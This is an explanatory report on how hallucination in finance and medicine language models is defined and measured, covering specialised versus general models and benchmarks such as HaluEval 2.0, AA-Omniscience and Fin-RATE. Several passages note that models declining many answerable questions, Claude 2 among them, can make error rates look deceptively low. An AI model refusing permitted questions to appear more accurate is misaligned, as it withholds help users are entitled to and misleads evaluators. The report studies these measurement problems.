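# Hallucination in language models for finance and medicine, and the gap between specialised and general models

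## What counts as a hallucination, and which models are being compared

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or goes beyond the document the model was supposed to work from. True and false statements are usually worded equally fluently, so a reader without training in the subject has little basis for telling them apart. This matters in finance and medicine, where people often act on a single figure or finding.

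Suppose a company's annual report lists its 2024 profit as $28 million, but a model's summary of the report gives $82 million. A real example comes from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians marked the mistakes in models' responses to case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They marked one response for inaccurately reporting an "irregular pulse" among the patient's emergency department findings.

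Both are faithfulness errors because the text contradicts the supplied document or adds to it, which anyone with the document can check. A factual error contradicts what is true in the world. If the analyst asks for the 2024 profit without supplying a report and the model answers 82 million, only an outside source will expose the mistake. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the games took place according to the document is factually correct but unfaithful to its source. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats a misprint is factually wrong.

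Researchers define hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues limit it to text that is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, so a model trained up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is out of date but has not hallucinated. For a patient, though, a superseded drug guideline can be as misleading as an invented one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, include incoherent and unverified statements but exempt suitably hedged ones. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, use seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions, which a stricter definition would treat as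 other kinds of error.

Omissions differ from false statements. A discharge summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless lists incomplete answers as a type of hallucination, such as giving eight book titles when the question asked for ten. An abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, asserts nothing false, but it can make a model's score look better than it should. In the same paper's tests, Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, declined so many general-knowledge questions that its low error rate on them meant little. Low accuracy also differs from hallucination, since a model can fail to answer most questions and still say very little that is untrue.

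### The measures

For long answers, the usual method is to break the text into single statements and check each one. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the checkable statements from a response and judge them true, false or unknown, and counted only the false ones. Its judgements matched those of human labellers in 92.6% of cases in biomedicine and 94.7% in finance. For n responses they then computed two rates:

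- share of responses containing a false statement = (responses with at least one false statement) / n
- average share of false statements per response = (1/n) × the sum, over all responses, of (false statements in the response / all statements in the response)

A long response has more chances to contain at least one mistake, which raises the share of responses with a false statement, but its many true statements lower the average share of statements that are false. The two rates can therefore rank models in opposite order. On biomedical questions, 58.7% of the responses from Llama 2-Chat 7B contained a false statement, against 53.5% for Alpaca 7B, another small open model of 2023. But Alpaca had the higher average share of false statements, at 24.4% against 20.4%.

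Short questions with one right answer allow a simpler count. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, sort each answer into one of four grades. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. With c, p, i and a standing for the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers:

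- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- guess rate = i / (p + i + a)

The guess rate is how often a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part, among the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". The test's instructions to the model state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drug doses. It gets 60 right, 4 partly right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 12. Each answer contains ten statements, all true except the dose in the 24 wrong answers.

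| What one might call the "hallucination rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of false statements per response | 24 × (1/10) / 100 | 2.4% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 24 / 88 | 27% |
| Guess rate | 24 / (4 + 24 + 12) | 60% |

The answers are the same in every row.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Bang and colleagues put 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia to several 2024 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abstained on 83% of them, and GPT-4o, a large closed one, on 4%. When they did answer, Llama was wrong 48% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. Llama therefore gave a wrong answer to about 8% of all the questions and GPT-4o to about 43%. Their guess rates (wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined) were roughly 9% and 91%. Llama looks better on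 these last two measures, but it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, against 53% for GPT-4o.

A high guess rate can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives many false answers. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a guess rate of 100%, but gives only five false answers. The guess rate measures willingness to guess, which training can change, and should be read alongside accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and a guess rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. They also combine accuracy and willingness to guess in an index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Oddly, a model that abstained on every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

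### How makers build a specialised model

A general model, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen or Llama, learns from text on all subjects. Makers of specialised models mostly take one of these as a base model and train it further on medical or financial material. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of training, which many makers apply one after another.

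Continued pretraining trains the base model further on its original task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), but with text from the field. In medicine, this text includes journal articles, textbooks and patient records; in finance, it includes filings and news. EHR-R1's developers, for example, used 3.5 million patient records. The aim is to get the field's facts and vocabulary into the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

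Instruction fine-tuning, which Ren and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on questions paired with good answers, often with the reasoning written out. Google trained Med-PaLM on examples that medical experts had written or checked. Expert time is expensive, so many developers generate the examples with a stronger general model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The medical model then learns its reasoning from the general model and may also pick up some of its mistakes.

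In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can simply be whether the model picked the right option in a multiple-choice question, in which case declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong answer. A variant replaces scores with pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred.

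A clinical tool is a product for clinicians that includes a language model. The best-known example, OpenEvidence, takes a question in ordinary language and returns a summary with linked references, according to a review for librarians (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). Its maker has licensing deals with several publishers, including the New England Journal of Medicine, and says it trained the model on that journal's full text. So the tool may well contain a specialised model, but it also relies on retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Other products for hospitals put a general model behind a medical interface, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026).

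A false statement from a clinical tool may come from the model itself, from a search that missed the right paper, or from the model misusing a good paper. The tool's output also shifts as the collection of papers it searches changes. Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence the same question about cervical screening twice, a month apart, and got 13 references the first time and 23 the second.

### From BloombergGPT to 2026

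In March 2023, the data company Bloomberg presented a finance model with 50 billion parameters (another word for weights). *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the company trained it from scratch, rather than adapting a base model, on more than 700 billion tokens, mixing general text with financial documents that its analysts had collected over forty years. *Large Language Models in Finance* (2023), a survey, reports an average score of 62.5 for it, against 54.4 for BLOOM, an open general model more than three times its size. A rival project, *FinGPT* (2023), soon objected that outsiders could access neither the model nor its data, and that such a model dates quickly because markets move fast and is expensive to retrain.

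There are many more specialised models for medicine. Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 did well on medical examination questions, and Med-Gemini extended the approach to images. Meditron in 2023 and Med42 in 2024 were open models, whose weights anyone could download. Later models, such as HuatuoGPT-o1 and Baichuan-M2, add reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length. Google's open MedGemma reached version 1.5 in January 2026, going by the reference list of *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests. Developers also still release very small models, such as *MedLLM* (2026), with under a billion parameters. The companies behind the general models have also entered the field, with ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare.

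Researchers mostly study general models, so evidence about specialised models is thin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, reviewed 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that models built for biomedicine made up 1.63% of all model mentions.

### Four differences in one comparison

Models differ in at least four ways that bear on hallucination: they can be specialised or general, open or closed, small or large, and old or new. In principle, these vary independently. BloombergGPT was specialised and closed, Meditron was specialised and open, and general models can be either open or closed. In practice, the specialised models researchers can easily get are open, often small, and built on base models that were already dated when the medical training began.

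If a medical model of 7 billion parameters from 2023 makes more false statements than a closed frontier model (one of the strongest general models of the day), its medical training may have done harm. But the medical model is also smaller, so it has less room to store facts, and its base model belongs to an earlier generation. The frontier model's maker also probably spent far more on the later training that shapes when a model abstains. A single comparison can't show how much each of these four factors contributed to the difference.

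The comparison can even make specialisation look harmful when it helped. Suppose the base model errs on 40% of questions, medical training brings this down to 35%, and the frontier general model errs on 15%. The specialised model looks 20 points worse than the general one, although specialisation made it 5 points better. Kim and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they test Meditron and Med-Alpaca, open medical models from 2023, against OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, closed general models released more than a year later. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence that medical fine-tuning does not work, because the systems also differed in generation, training scale and overall capability.

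The remedy is to compare a specialised model with its own base model, or with a general model of the same size and age. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* does this by testing MedGemma against Gemma 3 models of equal size. Its other comparisons are unmatched, and the most expensive competitor in them cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma.

The effect of a model being open or closed is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues report a clear gap in favour of closed models, but all six of their open models had 7 or 13 billion parameters. Within a family, the larger version hallucinated less, so size probably explains some of the gap. Letting people download a model's weights does not change what the model writes. "Open" mostly stands in for the budget, data and size that tend to go with it. Clinical tools are closed products too, so comparing them with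 closed general models removes this difference. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared OpenEvidence and a competitor with three closed general models. However, retrieval is a further difference in that comparison.

Age is the difference between models that readers most easily overlook, because a new paper may test an old model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026, and the median for randomised trials was 21 months. Nearly a third of the publications that named a model gave too little detail to identify the version used.

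## Whether error rates are higher in finance and medicine than in other fields

Few researchers have tested the same language models across several fields and marked the answers in the same way, so there is little evidence on whether models hallucinate more in finance and medicine than elsewhere. Higher rates might be expected because both fields are technical and full of exact figures, but in the most direct comparison, from 2024, models made more false statements on general-knowledge questions than on questions about biomedicine or finance. However, the questions differed so much between fields that the result is weak evidence about the fields themselves. Newer tests cover much stronger models, but they mostly compare models within a field, not the difficulty of different fields.

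### The same models in five fields

Li and colleagues built the 2024 test, HaluEval 2.0, from six existing collections of questions. It has 8,770 questions: 1,535 in biomedicine, 1,125 in finance, 1,409 in science, 1,701 in education and 3,000 in general knowledge, which they call the open domain. To find questions that models were likely to get wrong, they had ChatGPT answer each candidate question three times and kept the question only if the answers' similarity in meaning fell below a threshold. The idea is that a model's answers tend to vary more when they are made up.

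Eleven models then answered the questions, five closed and six open, all now long out of date. GPT-4 marked the statements in their responses. To check its marking, two people labelled each of ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 of the questions, and a third checked the labels. GPT-4 agreed with the labellers least often in education, on 91.5% of judgements, and most often in finance.

Averaged over the eleven models, the share of responses containing a false statement was 33% in science, 44% in biomedicine, 46% in finance, 52% in education and 62% in general knowledge. Only science seemed clearly less prone to false statements than biomedicine and finance. All eleven models did worse on general knowledge than on biomedicine or finance, and the same holds for the average share of false statements per response.

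Li and colleagues suggest that training had not done enough to prevent hallucination on general knowledge. A simpler explanation is that they took their general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia, and picked the hardest ones, on which ChatGPT was likely to hallucinate.

The types of question also differ between fields. Experts wrote the biomedical questions, such as whether bacteria regulate a certain enzyme independently of their growth phase. A model could answer that one correctly half the time by guessing yes or no. The science questions are statements from an existing collection with a request to explain them added, so they already contain much of the content of a good answer. The finance questions came mainly from everyday conversation and websites, and include how long individuals in the United States must keep their records. The finance figure therefore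 describes household money questions and has little bearing on whether a model can read a balance sheet.

The ranking of the fields also depended on the models' instructions. On the 1,000 labelled questions, general knowledge initially had the highest share of responses with a false statement of the five fields, for both ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B. When Li and colleagues added example answers, written by ChatGPT, to the instructions, that share fell from 60% to 29% for ChatGPT, below finance (37%) and biomedicine (38%). For Llama 2-Chat 7B it fell from 77% to 54%, also below finance (63%) and biomedicine (60%). On average, about 18% of the statements in ChatGPT's general knowledge answers were false both before and after the change, so the answers had probably become shorter, with fewer statements that could be false.

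Li and colleagues also caution that their rates may be far above those of ordinary use, because they chose the questions to provoke hallucination.

### Whether the gap between models is wider in these fields

A related claim is that weaker models fall further behind in specialised fields than elsewhere. We can check this with the HaluEval 2.0 results, because the same models answered the questions in every field. The table compares Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open model, with two closed ones, ChatGPT and Claude 2. It shows the percentage of responses with at least one false statement.

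| Field | Llama 2-Chat 13B | ChatGPT | Claude 2 | Llama's gap to ChatGPT | Llama's gap to Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 52.61% | 14.66% | 28.76% | 38 points, 3.6 times | 24 points, 1.8 times |
| Finance | 53.48% | 25.34% | 35.91% | 28 points, 2.1 times | 18 points, 1.5 times |
| Science | 39.11% | 18.27% | 15.21% | 21 points, 2.1 times | 24 points, 2.6 times |
| Education | 62.12% | 33.13% | 36.84% | 29 points, 1.9 times | 25 points, 1.7 times |
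| General knowledge | 79.19% | 47.19% | 39.18% | 32 points, 1.7 times | 40 points, 2.0 times |

The gap in error rates with ChatGPT is widest in biomedicine, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. In finance, the gap is smaller than in general knowledge when measured as a difference (28 percentage points versus 32) but larger when measured as a ratio (2.1 versus 1.7). A ratio makes the gap look large when the better model makes few mistakes, because that model's error rate is the denominator.

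One can also compare the models by their good responses instead of their bad ones. ChatGPT gave 1.8 times as many responses without a false statement as Llama did in biomedicine, 1.6 times as many in finance and 2.5 times as many in general knowledge. By this measure, general knowledge has the widest gap. The same data can therefore support the claim that medicine widens the gap or the opposite claim, depending on which ratio one chooses.

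With Claude 2 as the closed model, biomedicine no longer stands out, since its 24-point gap is about the same as those in science and education. Finance has the narrowest gap of the five fields by either calculation. The 40-point gap in general knowledge means little because Claude 2 declined so many of those questions. A third closed model, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, made false statements in 56.0% of its finance responses, a higher rate than Llama's.

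Averages over all the models vary less than comparisons between single pairs. In biomedicine, the five closed models averaged 31% and the six open ones 55%, a gap of 24 percentage points. In finance, the averages were 40% and 51%, a gap of 11 points. The gap in biomedicine was the widest of the five fields and the gap in finance the narrowest, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. All the open models were small, so the gap in biomedicine may be due as much to size as to openness.

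The wide gap between ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 13B in biomedicine also depends on the choice of questions. On the full set of 8,770, ChatGPT's share was 14.66% and Llama 2-Chat 13B's was 52.61%, which is 38 points higher, or 3.6 times as high. On the 1,000 labelled questions, the shares were 48.75% and 70.56%, a difference of 22 points, or 1.4 times. The gap in finance on these 1,000 questions was slightly wider, at 23 points. Li and colleagues had chosen them using the similarity of ChatGPT's own answers, which raised ChatGPT's share the most. The full set had already been through a similar filter, so ChatGPT's lead on ordinary questions may well have been larger than the table suggests.

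### What current tests report by field

AA-Omniscience, a more recent test that Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, grouped into six fields: Health; Business; Law; Software Engineering; Humanities and Social Sciences; and Science, Engineering and Mathematics. Business is the closest to finance.

Jackson and colleagues had a program based on GPT-5 write the questions. The program takes facts from authoritative publications, using the most recent version where possible, and turns them into questions with one short, exact answer. It then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous or depend on a particular text. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the documentation for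 a version of Python was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. The team also tried each question on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to keep the final set difficult. The models answer from memory, without documents or search.

Models from different laboratories led in different fields. Jackson and colleagues ranked the models by right answers minus wrong ones. xAI's Grok 4 came first in Health and in Science, Engineering and Mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first in Business. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in the other three fields and overall, so a hospital that chose the overall winner would not have had the top model for health questions. Lower rankings also varied by field. Grok 4 Fast was seventh in Science, Engineering and Mathematics but sixteenth overall. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) concluded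 that no model dominated.

Artificial Analysis's colour chart doesn't show whether models make more mistakes in Health than in Law, because it scales each field separately, with green for the best model in that field and red for the worst. The Health colours would stay the same if every model's health score fell by 20 points.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Scores run from −100 to 100. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score a year earlier was 4.8, on an easier set of questions. Models have clearly become much better at stating facts correctly and at holding back when they don't know them. But the breakdown by field is still a chart with a separate scale for each field, so it can't show whether models improved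 less in health or business than elsewhere.

A test of faithfulness errors has the same limitation. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gives models articles to summarise and counts how often the summaries contain something that the articles don't support. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that the rebuilt test grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 and now includes law, medicine and finance. The ranking uses each model's overall rate, so a high rate could come from the medical articles, the legal ones or the longest ones.

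Scores from a medical test and a separate test in another field are hard to compare because the tests rarely count the same thing. Artificial Analysis alone uses several scoring rules. In its test on long medical records, an answer passes if it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. In HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, a model earns points against a list of criteria. In a test on legal work, one material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. A model could score 60% on the first, 70% on the second and 20% on the third while making false statements at the same rate in all three.

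### How the choice of questions sets the rate

Filtering for difficulty can erase a real difference between fields. For example, models might miss 100 of 1,000 candidate questions on medicine and 400 of 1,000 on law. To make the test demanding, its makers might keep 100 questions that the models missed and 100 that they answered correctly in each field. Both fields would then have an error rate of 50%, although the original rate was four times as high in law. A different filtering rule could make medicine look worse than law.

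When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience to v1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not got worse. If one field had more of these easy questions than another, removing them would have raised its error rate more.

The model used to build a test can also affect the results. HaluEval 2.0 selected questions that ChatGPT answered inconsistently, which put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour models of the same family if the wording suits them. Such biases may be stronger in some fields than in others.

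Some rules also differ by field within a single test. AA-Omniscience generally excludes questions that depend on knowing a particular document, but makes an exception for law, where knowing a specific section of a statute is part of the job. The exception is sensible for testing legal knowledge, but it makes the legal questions a different kind of task from the health questions. Many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so a good result in Health or Law may not carry over to places with different drug approvals or courts.

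Comparing two models within one field is safer, because both answer the same questions, but the comparison still fails if one of the models was used to help choose those questions. When the gap between models is compared across fields, as in the claim that it is wider in medicine, the result depends on the questions in each field and on how the gap is calculated.

### How the judge sets the rate

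In HaluEval 2.0, GPT-4 marked responses using information from its training, without reference answers. The error rates exclude statements it labelled "unknown", so they probably understate errors in specialised fields. GPT-4 can detect an invented birthplace for a famous actor much more easily than an invented function for an obscure enzyme. If it has no information about the enzyme, it may label the claim "unknown", and the error isn't counted.

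A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Say that 5% of a model's statements are false in finance and in medicine alike. The judge wrongly flags 1% of the true statements in both fields. It catches 90% of the false ones in finance but only 60% in medicine, where it knows less. The rate it reports is

measured rate = (share of false statements caught × true rate) + (share of true statements flagged × (1 − true rate))

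This gives 0.90 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.45% in finance, and 0.60 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 3.95% in medicine. Medicine appears to have over a quarter fewer errors, although the true error rate is 5% in both fields. The judge is still right about more than 97% of the statements in each field, so its overall rate of agreement with experts would not reveal the problem.

In HaluEval 2.0, GPT-4 and the human labellers disagreed on 7.4% of judgements in biomedicine, which is large relative to the error rates being measured. On the full set of questions, GPT-4 marked an average of only 3.64% of the statements in ChatGPT's biomedical responses as false. The labellers worked on the harder 1,000 questions, where GPT-4 marked 14% as false, but even there the disagreement is about half as large as the error rate. The labellers also saw only ChatGPT's answers, so the level of disagreement might differ for small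 open models, whose mistakes may be cruder and easier to spot.

False alarms inflate error rates more when whole responses are counted instead of individual statements. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of true statements, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 9.6% of error-free responses that contain ten statements (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 26% of those that contain thirty. A field whose questions call for long explanations can therefore look worse than a field of short answers, even if the model makes no more errors in it.

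The judge in AA-Omniscience has an easier task, since it compares a short answer with a reference answer. Jackson and colleagues chose the first judge, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other candidates did, but their instructions to it are inconsistent about figures. One example counts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is a profit of 100 million. Another counts "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million, because the answer gives more detail than necessary. This inconsistency is more likely to affect questions about company accounts than questions about anatomy.

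Artificial Analysis replaced that judge twice during 2026. After the second change, in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, moved by less than a point. This is weaker evidence of stability for AA-Omniscience than for the index, because AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the index at the time. A shift of eight points in both of the test's components would have moved the index by only about one point, and a shift in a single field would be even harder to notice.

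Tests based on summaries can also count true statements as hallucinations because the article doesn't contain them. If an article mentions a hospital in Lyon and the summary adds that Lyon is in France, a strict checker may count this harmless addition as a hallucination. A model that spells out an abbreviation in a patient's notes is also adding information. This usually helps the reader, but some abbreviations have two meanings, and choosing the wrong one is a dangerous error. It takes someone who knows the field to tell the helpful additions from the dangerous ones.

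### What a fair comparison would need

The claim that error rates are "higher in medicine" can mean two things, and a fair test of each needs different questions. It can mean that models give false answers to a larger share of the medical questions people really ask than of the legal or historical ones. Researchers would test this with random samples of real questions from each field, including the easy ones. It can also mean that models are worse at medicine itself, which researchers would test with questions matched across fields by form, answer length and how widely known the facts are. The two tests could give opposite results, because people may ask mostly simple medical questions, which models answer well, even if models do worse on medical facts than on equally obscure facts from other fields.

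A fair comparison of error rates between fields would need experts to take part from the beginning, and in the same way in every field. Norman and colleagues concluded from their own small test, with 64 questions about politics and medicine, that a measure of hallucination lacks validity when experts are missing from the early stages. A political consultant helped write the political questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public sources, and a physician supplied plausible diagnoses afterwards. If experts help write the questions in one field but only the answers in the other, a difference in error rates may reflect this difference in procedure.

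Studies should check the judge separately in each field, on answers from every type of model they compare, because one overall agreement figure is not enough. They should report how many false statements the judge catches and how many true ones it wrongly flags, so that others can correct the measured rates with the formula above. They should also report abstentions alongside those rates, because otherwise a model that declines most medical questions will make medicine look safe.

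Comparing fields also requires enough questions in each one. Artificial Analysis made 600 of the original AA-Omniscience questions public, a tenth of the total, or 100 per field if split evenly. An error rate of 50% measured on 100 questions has a margin of about 10 points either way. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against using the public set for results by field. HaluEval 2.0 had more than 1,000 questions in every field, which reduces the margin to about 3 points. Its weakness is how its makers chose the questions, which adding more would not have fixed.

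Norman and colleagues also want questions, code and scores to be open so that others can repeat a test. The usual objection is that public questions end up in training data, after which a good score may only reflect memorisation. So far there is little sign of this in AA-Omniscience. When v1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Test developers could publish some of their questions and watch for a growing difference between scores on the public and private sets.

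Finally, an error rate counts every false statement equally. A wrong drug dose and a wrong film release date each add one error, so a field with a few dangerous mistakes can look better than one with many trivial ones. If experts graded the severity of each error separately, a field where 5% of answers contain a mistake, half of them harmful, would be rated less safe than one where 20% contain a mistake but hardly any are harmful.

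## How models go wrong on financial filings

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The main one is the annual report, or 10-K, which covers the business, its risks, management's account of the year and the audited financial statements. Companies also file quarterly reports (10-Qs) and notices of single events such as a merger (8-Ks). Much of an analyst's work is finding and comparing figures in these documents, and financial institutions are increasingly trying language models for this work.

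When a model has the filing in its input, its mistakes are mostly faithfulness errors, because the answer is in the text. For example, a model can know what a ratio means and still take a figure from the wrong row. By contrast, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models 1,560 questions from practice papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification and found that gaps in knowledge were the main cause of error.

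### One question, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks whether a company's current ratio improved between 2022 and 2023. The current ratio is current assets (cash and whatever should turn into cash within a year) divided by current liabilities (debts due within a year). The balance sheet gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Current assets | 450 | 420 |
| Current liabilities | 300 | 350 |

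The ratio rose from 1.2 to 1.5. A model has to take five steps to get there, and each can produce its own kind of error:

1. Find the passage. A filing may contain one balance sheet for the whole group and another for the parent company alone. The wrong one supplies real figures for a different question.
2. Read the table. "Total assets" is a few lines below "total current assets", and using it makes the ratio too high.
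3. Keep the company, year and unit straight. Swapping the two columns turns the rise into a fall. Overlooking the words "in millions" above the table turns $450 million into $450.
4. Calculate. Dividing liabilities by assets gives 0.67 for 2023.
5. Compare. Even with both ratios right, a model may write that the company's position weakened, or add a reason that the filing doesn't give.

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that failed at the second step on a question of this kind. Instead of extracting current assets and current liabilities from the balance sheet, it made up figures. The resulting ratios moved in the opposite direction to the real ones, so the model reached the opposite of the correct conclusion about the company. Correct arithmetic does not prevent this error, because the later steps use the invented figures.

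Two of their other cases went wrong at the third step. A model comparing two companies credited one of them, Cadiz, with the other's improved liquidity, when Cadiz's cash position had deteriorated. It also mixed 2021 data into its account of 2020. Another model gave two correct percentages from a company's revenue by region, 70% and 65%, but attached each to the wrong year. Both percentages appear in the filing, so searching for the numbers alone would not have revealed the error.

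### The Fin-RATE test

Most earlier tests, FinanceBench among them, ask about one company's filing at a time. Jiang and colleagues wanted questions closer to an analyst's work. They took 2,472 filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025, cut them into 15,311 passages and built 7,500 questions, 2,500 of each of these kinds:

- Single-document questions rest on one passage. The text supplied averages about 800 words.
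- Multi-year questions follow one company over time, and need three passages or about 35,700 words on average.
- Cross-company questions compare companies in the same year, and need five or six passages or about 43,700 words.

One cross-company question concerns the effect of COVID-19 on Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, and Veracyte, which sells diagnostic tests. To answer it, a model has to distinguish Eagle Materials' warning of possible harm from Veracyte's report of harm that had already happened.

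DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, wrote the questions and reference answers. It and another open model, Qwen3-235B, then checked them, and the team discarded any that either model faulted. People reviewed all the rest and recalculated the figures.

Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) graded each answer against the reference, using four labels. A correct answer covers every key point without error, a partial answer is sound but omits something essential, an incorrect answer contradicts the reference, and a failure is empty or off topic. Jiang and colleagues combined the three verdicts with weights tuned to fit human judgements, and reached 89% to 90% agreement on a sample of 4,500 questions. The grading models did not see the filing and were told not to penalise claims that the reference didn't mention, so many unsupported additions were not labelled incorrect.

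Human experts also answered the whole set. They got 92.4% of the single-document questions fully right, 85.9% of the multi-year ones and 82.7% of the cross-company ones, so the questions are fair. The best model for each kind of question scored 35 to 42 percentage points lower. The experts gave incorrect answers to 0.7% of the single-document questions and 2.5% of the cross-company ones, compared with 15.4% and 28.6% for GPT-5, the best model on the cross-company questions.

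### How far each group of models falls

In the main experiment, every model received the right passages, so the results do not depend on search. The 17 entries comprised three closed ones, ten general open models and four open models with financial fine-tuning. This is their average accuracy:

| Models | Single-document | Multi-year | Cross-company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 39.69% | 35.44% | 33.28% |
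| General open | 27.42% | 12.02% | 6.74% |
| Finance-tuned open | 23.91% | 4.60% | 1.27% |

Across all 17 models, accuracy falls from 28.8% on single-document questions to 14.4% on cross-year questions and 10.1% on cross-company questions. (The paper's abstract swaps the cross-year and cross-company drops.) The closed models lead the finance-tuned ones by 16 points on single-document questions and by 32 on cross-company questions. Their lead over general open models grows from 12 points to 27.

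Jiang and colleagues conclude that finance-tuned models know the field well, but that their performance drops sharply when they must compare companies. The researchers attribute this to training on single documents, which they think teaches a model familiar financial patterns and encourages it to use those patterns to fill in missing figures and relations.

However, the averages combine very different results. The three closed entries cover only two models, because GPT-4.1 appears both with and without web search. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored 38.6% on single documents and 28.9% across companies, while GPT-5 scored 43.0% and 43.6%. Web search does not explain the closed models' lead, since GPT-4.1 scored one to two points lower with it. Two of the four finance-tuned models lower their group's average because they could barely answer the single-document questions either. FinanceConnect-13B got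 7.1% of them right and TouchstoneGPT-7B got 0.4%.

### Financial training or size

Fin-R1, a finance-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters, had the highest single-document score at 57.48%, more than 14 points above GPT-5. But it scored 3.32% on cross-company questions.

All four finance-tuned models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so general models of about that size are a fairer comparison than GPT-5. The test included two:

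| Model | Type | Parameters | Single-document | Multi-year | Cross-company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Finance | 7 billion | 57.48% | 9.72% | 3.32% |
| TouchstoneGPT-7B | Finance | 7 billion | 0.36% | 0.80% | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 8 billion | 12.80% | 3.32% | 0.32% |
| FinanceConnect-13B | Finance | 13 billion | 7.12% | 0.80% | 0.04% |
| Fino1-14B | Finance | 14 billion | 30.68% | 7.08% | 1.64% |
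| Qwen3-14B | General | 14 billion | 26.40% | 5.68% | 1.68% |

On average, the finance-tuned models roughly match or beat the two general ones, scoring 23.9% against 19.6% on single documents and 1.3% against 1.0% on comparisons between companies. Small models of both types fail at these comparisons, so financial training alone can't explain the failure.

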